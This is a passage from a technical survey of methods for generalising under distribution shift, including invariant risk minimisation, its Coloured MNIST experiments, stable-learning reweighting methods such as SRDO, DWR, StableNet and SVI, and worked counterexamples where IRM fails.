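The pooled rule's predictions are slightly too large for the first environment and slightly too small for the second, so its gradients in the two environments have opposite signs. They cancel in the average because the pooled rule minimises the average risk. Squaring them before adding prevents the cancellation. The invariant rule and the rule that always predicts zero are the only two linear rules whose gradients are zero in both environments. The invariant rule has the lower risk, so the exact version of the scalar problem selects it.

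IRMv1 reaches this answer only in the limit of large $\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 41, the invariant rule has a lower objective than the pooled rule, but a compromise between them has a lower objective than either. The best weights are about (0.92, 0.23) at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and about (1.00, 0.03) at $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$. Even with the small weight on $X_2$ that remains in the second case, an intervention that fixed $X_2$ at one million would produce a squared error of about 680 million, compared with 880 billion for the pooled rule and at most 20 for the invariant one. Convergence is slow because, close to the invariant rule, the penalty grows only with the fourth power of the weight on $X_2$, while the risk falls in proportion to that weight.

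### Two rival methods

Worst-environment training, also known as group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the largest training risk after subtracting a baseline $r_e$ for each environment:

$$\min_f \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \big(R^e(f) - r_e\big)$$

The baselines stop a noisy environment from dominating just because its labels are hard to predict. Without them, the worst environment in the regression is $s = 20$ and the solution is (0.05, 0.95). If each baseline is the variance of $Y$, as some earlier work proposed, the worst environment is $s = 10$ and the solution is (0.09, 0.91), so neither choice gives a solution close to (1, 0).

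Changing the baselines would not help, because this kind of training minimises a weighted average of the training risks, and the baselines only change the weights. In this regression, the risk of any fixed rule is a straight-line function of $s$, so a weighted average of the two training risks equals the risk at some $s$ between 10 and 20. The learned coefficient on $X_2$ therefore lies between 0.91 and 0.95.

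This is a limitation only if future environments lie outside the range of the training environments. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) note in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* that robust optimisation assumes the test distribution is a mixture of the training distributions. If it is, minimising the worst training risk is a sensible choice, and IRM would give up accuracy for unnecessary protection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that in worst-environment training, small groups give noisy estimates of their risk and the model can overfit to them.

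The other competing approach comes from domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled data from a source environment and unlabelled data from a target environment. Many methods look for features that have the same distribution in both environments and train a classifier on them. In the three-variable regression, this would discard the causal variable.

Matching feature distributions can also do harm when only the frequency of the labels changes. Suppose half the source examples are positive and 90% of the target examples are. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them predicts "positive" equally often in both. A classifier that is perfect on the source will then label half the target examples positive, so its accuracy there is at most 60%. Arjovsky and colleagues give the maximum as 20%, but their own figures imply 60%. In their example, a classifier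 trained on the source alone would have worked well on the target.

A refinement matches the feature distributions separately for each label. This handles changes in how common each label is, but it fails if the mix of inputs within a label changes, for example if one environment has more 7s and fewer 9s among the digits from 5 to 9. Digit shape still predicts the label equally well, but the distribution of shape features within that label differs between environments.

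The usual justification for feature matching is a bound on the target error. The bound is the sum of the source error, the distance between the two feature distributions, and the lowest combined error that any classifier could achieve on both environments with those features. The last term depends on the representation, although users often treat it as a constant. Discarding informative features to bring the distributions together can increase it.

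### The linear theorem and its demand for environments

A predictor that is invariant across the training environments helps only if it stays invariant in other environments. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it does in a linear setting. The label is a linear function of hidden features $Z_1$ plus noise that is independent of them. Other hidden features, $Z_2$, may be related to $Z_1$ and to the noise in any way, and differently in each environment. The learner sees only $X$, a list of $d$ numbers that mix $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ linearly, so each number may blend causes and effects. $Z_1$ must be recoverable from $X$.

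Let $\Phi$ be a linear representation of rank $r$, meaning that it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the $d$ inputs. If $\Phi$ gives an invariant predictor across at least

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments, and these differ enough from one another, then the predictor is invariant across all environments. The proof works by contradiction. If the predictor were wrong, each environment would supply a vector that $\Phi$ has to map to zero. A representation of rank $r$ can do this only for vectors in a space of $d - r$ dimensions. The diversity condition, called linear general position, says that the vectors span more dimensions than that.

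With $d = 10$ inputs and a representation of rank 5, the formula gives $10 - 5 + 2 = 7$ environments. The definition of general position requires more than seven, so the minimum is eight. A representation of rank 1 requires more than 19. Higher ranks require fewer environments and preserve more information about the input.

Unlike the identification results of Peters and colleagues for linear Gaussian models, the theorem needs no Gaussian data, no causal graph and no particular kind of intervention. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, given enough environments, general position fails only for exceptional combinations of the inputs' covariances. The number of environments required is demanding, though, because it grows with the number of inputs. A small image of 14 by 14 pixels in two colour channels has 392 inputs, and for rank 1 the formula gives 783 environments.

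Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, and their examples support this. The three-variable regression has $d = 2$, so the formula gives three environments for rank 1, yet two were enough to identify the invariant rule. They also ran simulations with ten causes and ten effects of $Y$, using only three environments where the formula gives 12 for a representation that keeps ten dimensions. In some versions a hidden variable affected everything or the learner saw only scrambled inputs. In all eight versions IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction, and in most its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. Invariant causal prediction rejected most variables, including real causes.

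Arjovsky and colleagues had no theorem for nonlinear representations, which are the reason for using a neural network. They hoped to show that each additional environment removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions, but they report that they were "unable to phrase" a suitable diversity condition and prove that it almost always holds. Kamath and colleagues later proved a partial result. If there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and the environments vary analytically (smoothly in a strict mathematical sense) with some underlying parameter, then almost any two distinct environments are enough for the ideal IRM objective. Their proof for the scalar version behind IRMv1 needs a continuum of training environments.

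### Coloured MNIST

To test IRMv1 on a neural network, Arjovsky and colleagues built a task from the MNIST handwritten digits in which colour is a better guide to the label than shape during training and a misleading one afterwards. They made each example as follows:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip this label with probability 25%. The result is the label that the network has to predict.
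3. Colour the digit red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap the colours with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

A classifier that recognises the shape perfectly is therefore right 75% of the time in every environment. One that uses only colour is right 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Worst-environment training would not help either, because colour's worst training accuracy, 80%, is still higher than the 75% achievable from shape.

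A red digit has label 1 in about 80% of cases in the first environment and 90% in the second. The conditional expectation of the label given colour therefore differs between the environments, and no single classifier based on colour is optimal in both. A digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 in 75% of cases in both environments. IRM can reject colour only because of the difference between 80% and 90%.

The results are averages over ten runs.

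| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM did far worse than guessing in the test environment because it had mostly learned colour. On fresh data from the two training environments, no rule based on shape and colour could achieve more than 85% accuracy. ERM's training accuracy was higher than that, so it had probably also memorised some of the random label flips. IRMv1's accuracy was almost 17 percentage points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher in the test. Its test accuracy was about six points below that of the greyscale model, which has no access to colour.

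Kamath and colleagues calculated what each method should do with unlimited data by reducing every image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. They coded the labels as −1 and +1 and used squared error. The ERM solution predicts 0.89 when both bits point to +1 and 0.31 when only colour does, so its sign always follows the colour and it would be wrong on 90% of test examples. The IRM solution predicts 0.5 or −0.5 according to shape alone, and the scalar version finds the same solution. The trained networks behaved roughly as the theory predicts, though the prediction would change with different error rates for shape and colour.

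Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the probability of label 1 against the network's output in each environment. The curves agreed much better for IRMv1 than for ERM, but they separated at extreme outputs, where there were few examples, so IRMv1 was not perfectly invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues also concede that matching feature distributions separately for each label could in principle solve this task just as well, since the mix of digits is the same in all three environments. Coloured MNIST therefore shows that IRM has an advantage over ERM, but not that it has one over label-by-label matching.

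### How the network reached 67%

The test environment was also used to choose the model. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept those with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments, but chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. In a real application, nobody would have labelled data from the future environment. The practice spread with the benchmark, and *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) describes choosing settings on data from the test domain as standard for Coloured MNIST.

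To see how much this selection mattered, Kamath and colleagues ran both methods 100 times with random settings, using squared error. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM overall, so selection does not fully explain its advantage. But when they chose the IRMv1 network with the best training objective, its test loss was notably worse than always predicting zero. Good settings existed, but results from the training environments were not enough to identify them.

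IRM is also sensitive to its training schedule. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) gives the original recipe as 500 passes over the data, including a 190-pass warm-up, with a penalty weight of one million. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022), Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, two of whom had helped to invent IRM, found that IRMv1 reached only 54.0% test accuracy from a random start, even when they chose the penalty weight and stopping point on the test set. After a period of ordinary training it reached 68.9%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained without colour, but the result depended heavily on how long that period lasted.

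They then started IRMv1 from the desired solution, a network that had learned shape from images without the colour cue, and used the largest penalty weight in their range. During training the network came to rely on colour, and its test accuracy fell. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such penalties are too strong for reliable optimisation and yet too weak to enforce invariance. The three-variable regression shows how the penalty can be too weak, since its IRMv1 minimum keeps some weight on the spurious feature at any finite $\lambda$.

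To fix this, they built a network that already contained several different useful features, froze it, and trained only the classifier on top with the IRMv1 penalty. This gave 69.9%, which suggests that much of the difficulty is getting a network to learn the shape feature at all when colour offers an easier way to reduce the loss. Lopez-Paz makes the related point that each label carries only a few bits of information, which leaves the choice between possible mechanisms badly underdetermined.

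## Stable learning by reweighting a single dataset

Invariant risk minimisation needs training data labelled by environment. Since about 2018, a group around Peng Cui of Tsinghua University, including Kun Kuang, Zheyan Shen and the Stanford economist Susan Athey, has developed methods that need only one dataset and no knowledge of the test data. They call this programme stable learning. *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2019) describes its aim as a predictor with uniformly small error on any data point.

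Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments*, judge a predictor by its average error over many test environments and by how much the error varies between them. They divide the inputs into stable features $S$, which affect the label $Y$, and noisy features $V$, which do not. Once $S$ is known, $V$ gives no further information about $Y$. The relation between $S$ and $Y$ is the same in every environment, and only the relation between $S$ and $V$ may change. The analyst does not know which features belong to which group.

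This is covariate shift, which would do little harm with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Stable learning is meant for the more common case where the model has the wrong form or there is too little data.

### How an irrelevant feature gets weight

Take 100 cases in which $S$ is −1 in 25, 0 in 50 and 1 in 25, and let $Y = S + S^2$. $V$ is either 0 or 1 and has no effect on $Y$, but it tends to be 1 when $S$ is not zero:

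| | $V = 1$ | $V = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ is −1 or 1 | 40 cases | 10 cases |
| $S$ is 0 | 10 cases | 40 cases |

In each cell of the top row, half the cases have $S = -1$ and half have $S = 1$.

Suppose an analyst fits a linear model in $S$ and $V$. Least squares gives

$$\hat{Y} = 0.2 + S + 0.6V$$

The model has no $S^2$ term, so it uses $V$ as a proxy. This lowers the mean squared error on the training data to 0.16, compared with 0.25 for $0.5 + S$, the best rule without $V$. But if the association reverses in a new environment, so that $V$ is usually 0 when $S$ is nonzero, the error of the rule with $V$ rises to 0.52, while the error of the rule without $V$ stays at 0.25.

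If the analyst had included $S^2$, least squares would have given $V$ no weight. The problem arises only when the model is misspecified and $V$ is statistically dependent on the part of the truth that the model leaves out. *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift* (Kuang, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) derives this for any omitted function of $S$.

Even a small omission from the model can cause a large error in the coefficients when inputs are strongly correlated. Shen and colleagues prove that if the omitted part never exceeds $\delta$, the error is at most $2\delta/\gamma + \delta$, where $\gamma^2$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. For two standardised inputs with correlation $\rho$, $\gamma^2$ is $1 - \rho$, so $1/\gamma$ is 1.4 at a correlation of 0.5, 3.2 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.99. The bound assumes infinite data, so collecting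 more does not lower it.

Weighting the cases so that $S$ and $V$ become independent solves the problem. In the table, each case in the two large cells gets a weight of 0.625 and each case in the two small cells gets a weight of 2.5, so every cell counts as 25 cases. $S$ now has the same distribution whether $V$ is 0 or 1, so $V$ can no longer stand in for $S^2$. Weighted least squares then returns $0.5 + S$.

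### Three ways to find the weights

Nobody knows in advance which feature is $V$, so the algorithms try to make all the inputs independent of one another.

The 2018 method borrows from the study of treatment effects. To estimate what a drug does from hospital records, statisticians often reweight the patients so that those who took it and those who did not have the same mix of ages and illnesses. Kuang and colleagues treat every feature as if it were the drug, and look for one set of weights that balances all the others each time. For features that are 0 or 1, they minimise

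$$\sum_j \big\| \bar{X}_{-j}(X_j = 1) - \bar{X}_{-j}(X_j = 0) \big\|^2$$

where $\bar{X}_{-j}(X_j = 1)$ is the weighted average of all the other features among cases with $X_j = 1$. In the example, 80% of the cases with $V = 1$ have a nonzero $S$, compared with 20% of those with $V = 0$. After weighting, both figures are 50%.

One exact solution weights each case by the inverse of the probability of its combination of features. This requires every combination to occur, a condition called overlap. Twenty binary features have more than a million combinations, and Kuang and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is a strong assumption. Their full algorithm relaxes this assumption by first compressing the features with an autoencoder, a network that learns a short code from which it can reconstruct its input.

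SRDO, the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator of Shen and colleagues, turns the search for weights into a classification problem:

1. Make an artificial dataset by drawing each feature separately at random from its own column. This keeps each feature's distribution but breaks every link between features.
2. Train a classifier to tell artificial rows from real ones.
3. Weight each real row by the classifier's probability that it is artificial, divided by the probability that it is real.

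Suppose there are 100 real and 100 artificial rows. A cell of the table with 40 real cases has about 25 artificial ones, so its ratio is 25/40, or 0.625. A cell with 10 real cases has a ratio of 25/10, or 2.5.

Shen and colleagues tried SRDO on house prices in King County in the United States. They trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and tested on six building periods up to 2015. SRDO did about as well as the other methods on the two earliest periods and clearly better on the four later ones, where the houses differed more from the training set.

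Decorrelated weighting regression (DWR), from the 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues, has a simpler target. It chooses weights to bring the covariance between every pair of features close to zero, and fits the regression at the same time. Zero covariance rules out only linear dependence. In the example, $S$ is −1 as often as 1 when $V = 1$, so the covariance of $S$ and $V$ is zero before any weighting. Equal weights already meet DWR's target, and with them $V$ keeps its coefficient of 0.6. Kuang and colleagues note that the analyst can add powers of the features to the list. Adding $S^2$ would work here, but an analyst who thought of it could have put it straight into the regression.

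### The zero-coefficient theorem

For several years these methods had experiments behind them but little general theory. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, supplied it by treating the methods as a way of selecting features. They define the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set $S$ of inputs that satisfies

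$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$$

These inputs predict the average label as well as all the inputs together. By the theorem, if the weights make all the inputs independent with mean zero, weighted least squares on infinite data gives every input outside this set a coefficient of exactly zero. This holds even if the true relation between $S$ and $Y$ is not linear.

When the inputs are independent and centred, the coefficient on $V$ is the weighted average of $VY$ divided by that of $V^2$. The average of $Y$ depends only on $S$, which is now independent of $V$, so the average of $VY$ is the average of $V$ times the average of $Y$. The average of $V$ is zero, so the coefficient is zero.

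The theorem assumes that every combination of input values has positive probability and that certain weighted averages are finite. To extend the result to new data, Xu and colleagues also assume that the shift is a covariate shift and that the test inputs cover the same range as the training inputs.

The guarantee for the features worth keeping is weaker. For each of them, some set of independence weights gives a nonzero coefficient, but a particular set may not. If the example had $Y = S^2$ with no linear term, the weighted regression would also give $S$ a coefficient of zero, and the method would discard the only cause. Xu and colleagues call such failures very rare. They do require an exact cancellation, but a nearly symmetric relation would leave a coefficient that is hard to distinguish from zero in a finite sample.

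With finite data, the error in the coefficients has two main parts. One shrinks as the number of cases grows. The other comes from errors in the weights and disappears only if the weights become accurate.

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on 10,000 simulated cases with five stable and five unstable features. SRDO and DWR identified the stable features better than eight standard selection methods. DWR failed to identify them when a neural network had generated the labels and the spurious correlation was strong, which is expected because DWR removes only linear dependence.

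### StableNet: decorrelating the features of a deep network

Photographs have no predefined features to decorrelate, so StableNet, introduced in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021), reweights the training images to decorrelate the features that a network computes just before its final classifier. Dependence between these features is often nonlinear, so the method needs a measure that captures more than covariance and is fast enough to compute during training.

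It uses random Fourier features, which are functions of the form

$$h(x) = \sqrt{2}\cos(\omega x + \phi)$$

with $\omega$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\phi$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. For each pair of network features, the method passes both through several such functions, usually five each, and adds up the squared covariances between the results. If two variables are independent, every function of one has zero covariance with every function of the other. In the example above, $S$ and $V$ have zero covariance, but $\cos(S)$ is 1 when $S = 0$ and 0.54 when $S$ is −1 or 1, so it does covary with $V$.

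StableNet alternates between training the network to classify the weighted images and adjusting the image weights to reduce dependence among the network's current features. A training batch holds too few images to estimate this dependence well, so StableNet also keeps running averages of features and weights from earlier batches. After training, it doesn't need image weights to classify new images.

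The experiments used four collections of images. PACS has seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. VLCS combines photographs of five kinds of object from four older datasets. NICO has 19 categories, each in ten contexts such as "on grass" or "running", and MNIST-M has handwritten digits on backgrounds cut from 200 photographs. Zhang and colleagues call each style, source or context a domain, and tested on domains that the training data lacked. They did this under four conditions:

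- **Classic:** the training domains supply similar numbers of images.
- **Unbalanced:** one training domain supplies five times as many images as each of the others.
- **Unbalanced and flexible:** in addition, the dominant domain differs from class to class.
- **Adversarial:** in addition, the background that dominates one digit in training dominates a different digit in the test.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The plain network is a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, except on MNIST-M, where it is a smaller network.

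| Test | Plain network | Best rival | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, PACS | 79.9 | 85.2 | 84.7 |
| Classic, VLCS | 72.5 | 76.2 | 77.7 |
| Unbalanced, PACS | 72.9 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| Unbalanced, VLCS | 61.5 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| Unbalanced and flexible, NICO | 51.7 | 57.6 | 59.8 |
| Adversarial, MNIST-M, random backgrounds | 96.9 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Adversarial, MNIST-M, 95% from one background | 66.1 | 71.4 | 75.5 |

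StableNet beat the plain network in every row. On MNIST-M its lead grew from less than half a point with random backgrounds to more than nine points when one background supplied 95% of a digit's training images. This is consistent with the gain coming from breaking the link between digit and background. A version that removed only linear correlations did worse on NICO.

These results do not confirm the theorem, because it concerns a fixed list of inputs, some of which are irrelevant, whereas StableNet changes its features throughout training. A single learned feature may respond partly to a dog and partly to the water around it, and making that feature independent of the others would not separate the two. Zhang and colleagues also show maps of the pixels that most affect each prediction. StableNet's maps concentrate on the animal more than the plain network's do, but they are only illustrations.

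### The cost in sample size

Weighting makes a dataset behave like a smaller one, because a few cases carry much of the total weight. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, 80 cases have weight 0.625 and 20 have weight 2.5. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 156.25, so the effective sample size is 100²/156.25 = 64. If the cells hold 45, 5, 5 and 45 cases instead, the weights are 0.56 and 5, and the effective sample size drops to 36. Ten cases then have half the total weight, and an outlier among them can shift the whole fit.

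For two evenly split binary features with correlation $\rho$, reweighting leaves an effective sample size of $n(1 - \rho^2)$. The loss can be much larger for continuous features. If two inputs are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 or more, the weights that make them independent while preserving each input's distribution have infinite variance. The method therefore loses the most effective sample size where correlations are strong, which is also where ordinary least squares is most at risk.

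The algorithms also reduce the effective sample size by removing harmless correlations. A cow's legs and head, for example, are both reliable features, so making them independent does not help. Yu, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence*, simulated data in which the stable features had correlations of 0.9 with one another. At small sample sizes, DWR reduced the effective size to as little as a tenth of the actual number of cases.

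The loss was large enough to cancel the benefit. With 1,000 cases, the average error over the test environments was 0.586 for DWR and 0.601 for SRDO, but 0.435 for ordinary least squares. The errors of DWR and SRDO varied less between environments but were consistently high. Even in its worst environment, least squares had an error of 0.572, lower than DWR's average. Shen and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in simulations, where SRDO predicted no better than least squares with 500 cases and clearly better with 10,000. However, the term they added to mimic misspecification was itself linear in the inputs, so this is a weak test.

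### Selecting variables and averaging weights

Sparse variable independence (SVI), which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2022, tries to preserve the harmless correlations. It starts with DWR's weights and fits a weighted model with a penalty on the number of features used, which gives each feature an estimated probability of being stable. It then recomputes the weights, multiplying the covariance of features $i$ and $j$ by $1 - p_i p_j$, where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their probabilities. If both features are probably stable, this factor is close to zero and they can stay correlated. After several rounds, SVI discards the features with low probabilities and fits an ordinary unweighted model to the rest, so the final fit uses the whole sample.

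The penalty also makes perfect independence unnecessary. Yu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a sparse regression selects exactly the stable features if their correlations with the unstable ones are weak enough. In the simulation with 1,000 cases, SVI had an average error of 0.356 and a worst error of 0.415, both well below those of least squares.

They also predicted whether people had a high income, training on white women and testing on nine other combinations of race and sex. The methods had nearly the same accuracy on the other groups of women. All the methods did worse on men, but SVI lost less accuracy than the rest.

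*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler method, sample weight averaging (SAWA). Many sets of weights satisfy the decorrelation target about equally well, and the one an algorithm finds depends on its random starting point. SAWA runs the algorithm ten times and averages the weights. Under some conditions on the algorithm, the average of several solutions is also a solution, and it is less erratic than any one of them. SAWA can be added to DWR, SRDO or SVI, and the ten runs can be done in parallel.

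The table shows the average error over test environments in simulations with strong correlations among the stable features. Lower is better.

| Method | 1,000 cases | 2,000 cases | 15,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.393 | 0.388 | 0.382 |
| DWR | 0.600 | 0.464 | 0.391 |
| DWR with SAWA | 0.507 | 0.407 | 0.375 |
| SRDO | 0.405 | 0.410 | 0.428 |
| SRDO with SAWA | 0.392 | 0.407 | 0.418 |
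| SVI | 0.376 | 0.380 | 0.409 |
| SVI with SAWA | 0.359 | 0.376 | 0.340 |

Averaging helped every time, but DWR with SAWA was still worse than least squares at 1,000 and 2,000 cases. Averaging removes only the variation that comes from random starting points. In the four-cell example, independence fixes the total weight of each cell as long as the features keep their own distributions, so averaging could not raise the effective size above 64.

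SVI also has a weakness, because it relies on the unstable features not being strongly correlated with one another. When Yu and colleagues dropped that condition and strengthened the spurious correlation, SVI's error with 1,000 cases was 0.706, or 0.653 with SAWA, compared with 0.602 for least squares. SRDO with SAWA had the lowest error, at 0.465. An analyst with a single dataset cannot easily tell which of these situations applies, since that depends on which features are unstable.

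### When the unreliable feature is an effect of the label

All these methods assume that $V$ gives no information about $Y$ once $S$ is known. More data and better weights do not help when this assumption fails. The three causal diagrams in the 2018 paper by Kuang and colleagues show $S$ and $V$ as independent, $S$ as a cause of $V$, and $V$ as a cause of $S$, but none includes an arrow from $Y$ to $V$.

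In the two-variable example of invariant causal prediction, $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise, and the best prediction is $0.5X_1 + 0.5X_2$. Weights that depend only on the inputs change how much each combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ counts, but they cannot change the average label for that combination. This rule already gives that average for every combination, so weighted least squares gives coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5 again, even if the weights make $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent. If an intervention later raises $X_2$ by 10 without affecting $Y$, every prediction rises by 5.

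This is consistent with the theorem of Xu and colleagues. $X_2$ improves the prediction, so it belongs to the minimal stable set by their definition, and the method correctly keeps it. The intervention changes the distribution of the label given the full input, and their assumptions exclude such concept shifts. But the word "stable" is misleading, because the set can contain a feature whose link to the label is easily broken. Colour, which depends on the noisy label in Coloured MNIST, is another such feature.

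The simulations described above could not have exposed this limit. They created a spurious correlation by keeping or dropping cases according to how closely $V$ matched $f(S)$, the part of the label that $S$ determines. The selection did not depend on the noise in the label, so $V$ carried no information about $Y$ beyond what $S$ provided. In real datasets, cases may instead be selected by the label itself together with $V$. If $S$ does not fully determine the label, such selection makes $V$ informative even when $S$ is known, and decorrelating the inputs will not remove its weight.

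As with invariant causal prediction, only data in which the link from $Y$ to $X_2$ has changed can show that $X_2$ is less reliable than $X_1$. Such data may come from recorded environments or from a mixture of environments that an algorithm can infer.

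## Constructed problems in which invariant risk minimisation fails

IRM fails even on small problems with unlimited data, where we can calculate its solution exactly. We can't blame the optimiser for these failures, as we could for IRMv1's difficulties on the coloured digits. Some come from the IRM objective itself, and others only from the penalty used to approximate it.

### Too few environments

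Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, study a classification problem with two blocks of hidden features. The label $y$ is −1 or +1, and the features are Gaussian:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The relation between $z_c$ and the label is the same in every environment, while the mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ of the second block depend on the environment. The learner receives only a one-to-one function of the two blocks.

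Suppose first that this function is linear. Let $z_c$ be a single feature with mean $y$, let $z_e$ consist of two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and let every variance be 1. The two labels are equally common. The means of $z_1$ and $z_2$ are $2y$ and 0 in environment A, and 0 and $2y$ in environment B. The model is trained on A and B and tested on environment C, where the means are $-2y$ and 0.

| Predict the sign of | Accuracy in A and B | Accuracy in C |
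|---|---|---|
| $z_c$ | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| $z_1 + z_2$ | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| $z_c + z_1 + z_2$ | 95.8% | 28.2% |

Neither $z_1$ nor $z_2$ is stable on its own, but their sum has mean $2y$ and variance 2 in both training environments. The same classifier on the sum is therefore optimal in both, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. IRM selects $z_c + z_1 + z_2$ because it has the lowest training risk. ERM with a linear rule and logistic loss selects the same rule, so the constraint doesn't change the result in this example.

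Adding C to the training set would solve the problem. For a weighted sum $p^\top z_e$, the best classifier weight is proportional to $p^\top\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, so the sum looks invariant if this ratio is the same in every training environment. Each environment adds one linear equation for $p$. If $z_e$ has $d_e$ dimensions and there are at most $d_e$ environments with linearly independent means, the equations have a solution in which the ratio is nonzero. With one more environment, they generally have no solution except $p = 0$.

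Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that linear IRM recovers the right predictor when there are more than $d_e$ environments, apart from exceptional cases. If there are $d_e$ or fewer and their means are linearly independent, the lowest-risk solution always uses changing features. For example, if fifty independent aspects of the scenery vary between photographs, linear IRM needs at least 51 environments. The theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues counts every input dimension, so it guarantees success only with more environments, and it does not show that IRM fails with fewer.

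The error can also be large. With few environments, a feasible rule can ignore $z_c$ and still beat the invariant rule in training, as $z_1 + z_2$ does in the table.

### A predictor that switches rules away from the training data

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that extra environments would narrow down the solutions for nonlinear representations as well. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this hope fails for the penalised objective by constructing a predictor that behaves well almost everywhere in the training data and badly elsewhere. In the version where every $\sigma_e^2$ is 1, the construction is as follows:

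1. Around each training mean $\mu_e$ and its mirror image $-\mu_e$, draw a ball of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$, for some $\epsilon > 1$.
2. If $z_e$ lies inside a ball, let the representation output only $z_c$.
3. If $z_e$ lies outside all the balls, output both $z_c$ and $z_e$.
4. On top, use the classifier that ERM would learn for all the features.

In high dimensions, nearly all the points of a Gaussian lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{d_e}$ from its mean, so the balls contain almost the whole training distribution. The fraction outside is at most

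$$p_\epsilon = \exp\{-d_e \min(\epsilon - 1,\ (\epsilon-1)^2)/8\}$$

With $d_e = 200$ and $\epsilon = 2$, this is about one example in 70 billion. On all the others, the predictor is identical to the best invariant one. Only the examples outside the balls contribute to the gradient penalty, so the penalty shrinks in proportion to $p_\epsilon^2$. On those examples the predictor matches ERM, which has a lower risk than the invariant rule, so the penalised objective may even be lower for the false solution. The number of samples needed to distinguish the false solution from the invariant one grows exponentially with $d_e$.

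In a distant test environment, nearly every example falls outside the balls. Suppose there are five training environments, a typical example lies 14 units from its own mean, and the test mean is at least 62 units from each training mean and its mirror image. The theorem's bound then implies that the predictor matches ERM on more than 99.9% of test examples. If the changing features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, and ERM's classifier suited each training environment reasonably well, more than 97% of the predictions are wrong.

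This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. A network would have to learn a sharp switch at the edge of the training data, where it has almost no examples. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the example relies on environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. Still, the theorem shows that a low training penalty guarantees nothing about distant environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that if the training environments did cover the space of possible ones, ERM or worst-environment training should do just as well as IRM.

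### A two-bit rule that passes the scalar test

The counterexample of Kamath and colleagues uses their two-bit version of Coloured MNIST, but with the shape bit wrong in 10% of cases instead of 25%. The colour bit is wrong in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other, so shape predicts the label better in both. In the test environment, colour is wrong in 90% of cases. The counterexample involves neither high dimensions nor a shortage of environments. The table gives half the mean squared error.

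| Rule | Weights (shape, colour) | Colour wrong 20% | Colour wrong 25% | Colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.69, 0.25) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with unrestricted classifiers | (0.80, 0) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar version of IRM | (0.63, 0.33) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict zero | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The scalar version, which IRMv1 approximates, puts more weight on colour than ERM does and has a higher test loss. It requires only that multiplying all the predictions by one number would not reduce the risk. Where the two bits agree, its rule predicts ±0.96, slightly too large compared with the true averages of ±0.95 and ±0.93 in the two training environments. Where they disagree, it predicts ±0.29, too small compared with the true averages of ±0.38 and ±0.50. Scaling the predictions up would improve them where the bits disagree and worsen them where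 the bits agree, and the two effects cancel exactly.

More environments do not help. Write $a = 0.8$ for the average product of shape and label, $b$ for that of colour and label, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ for the weights on shape and colour. The scalar test requires

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2ab = w_1a + w_2b$$

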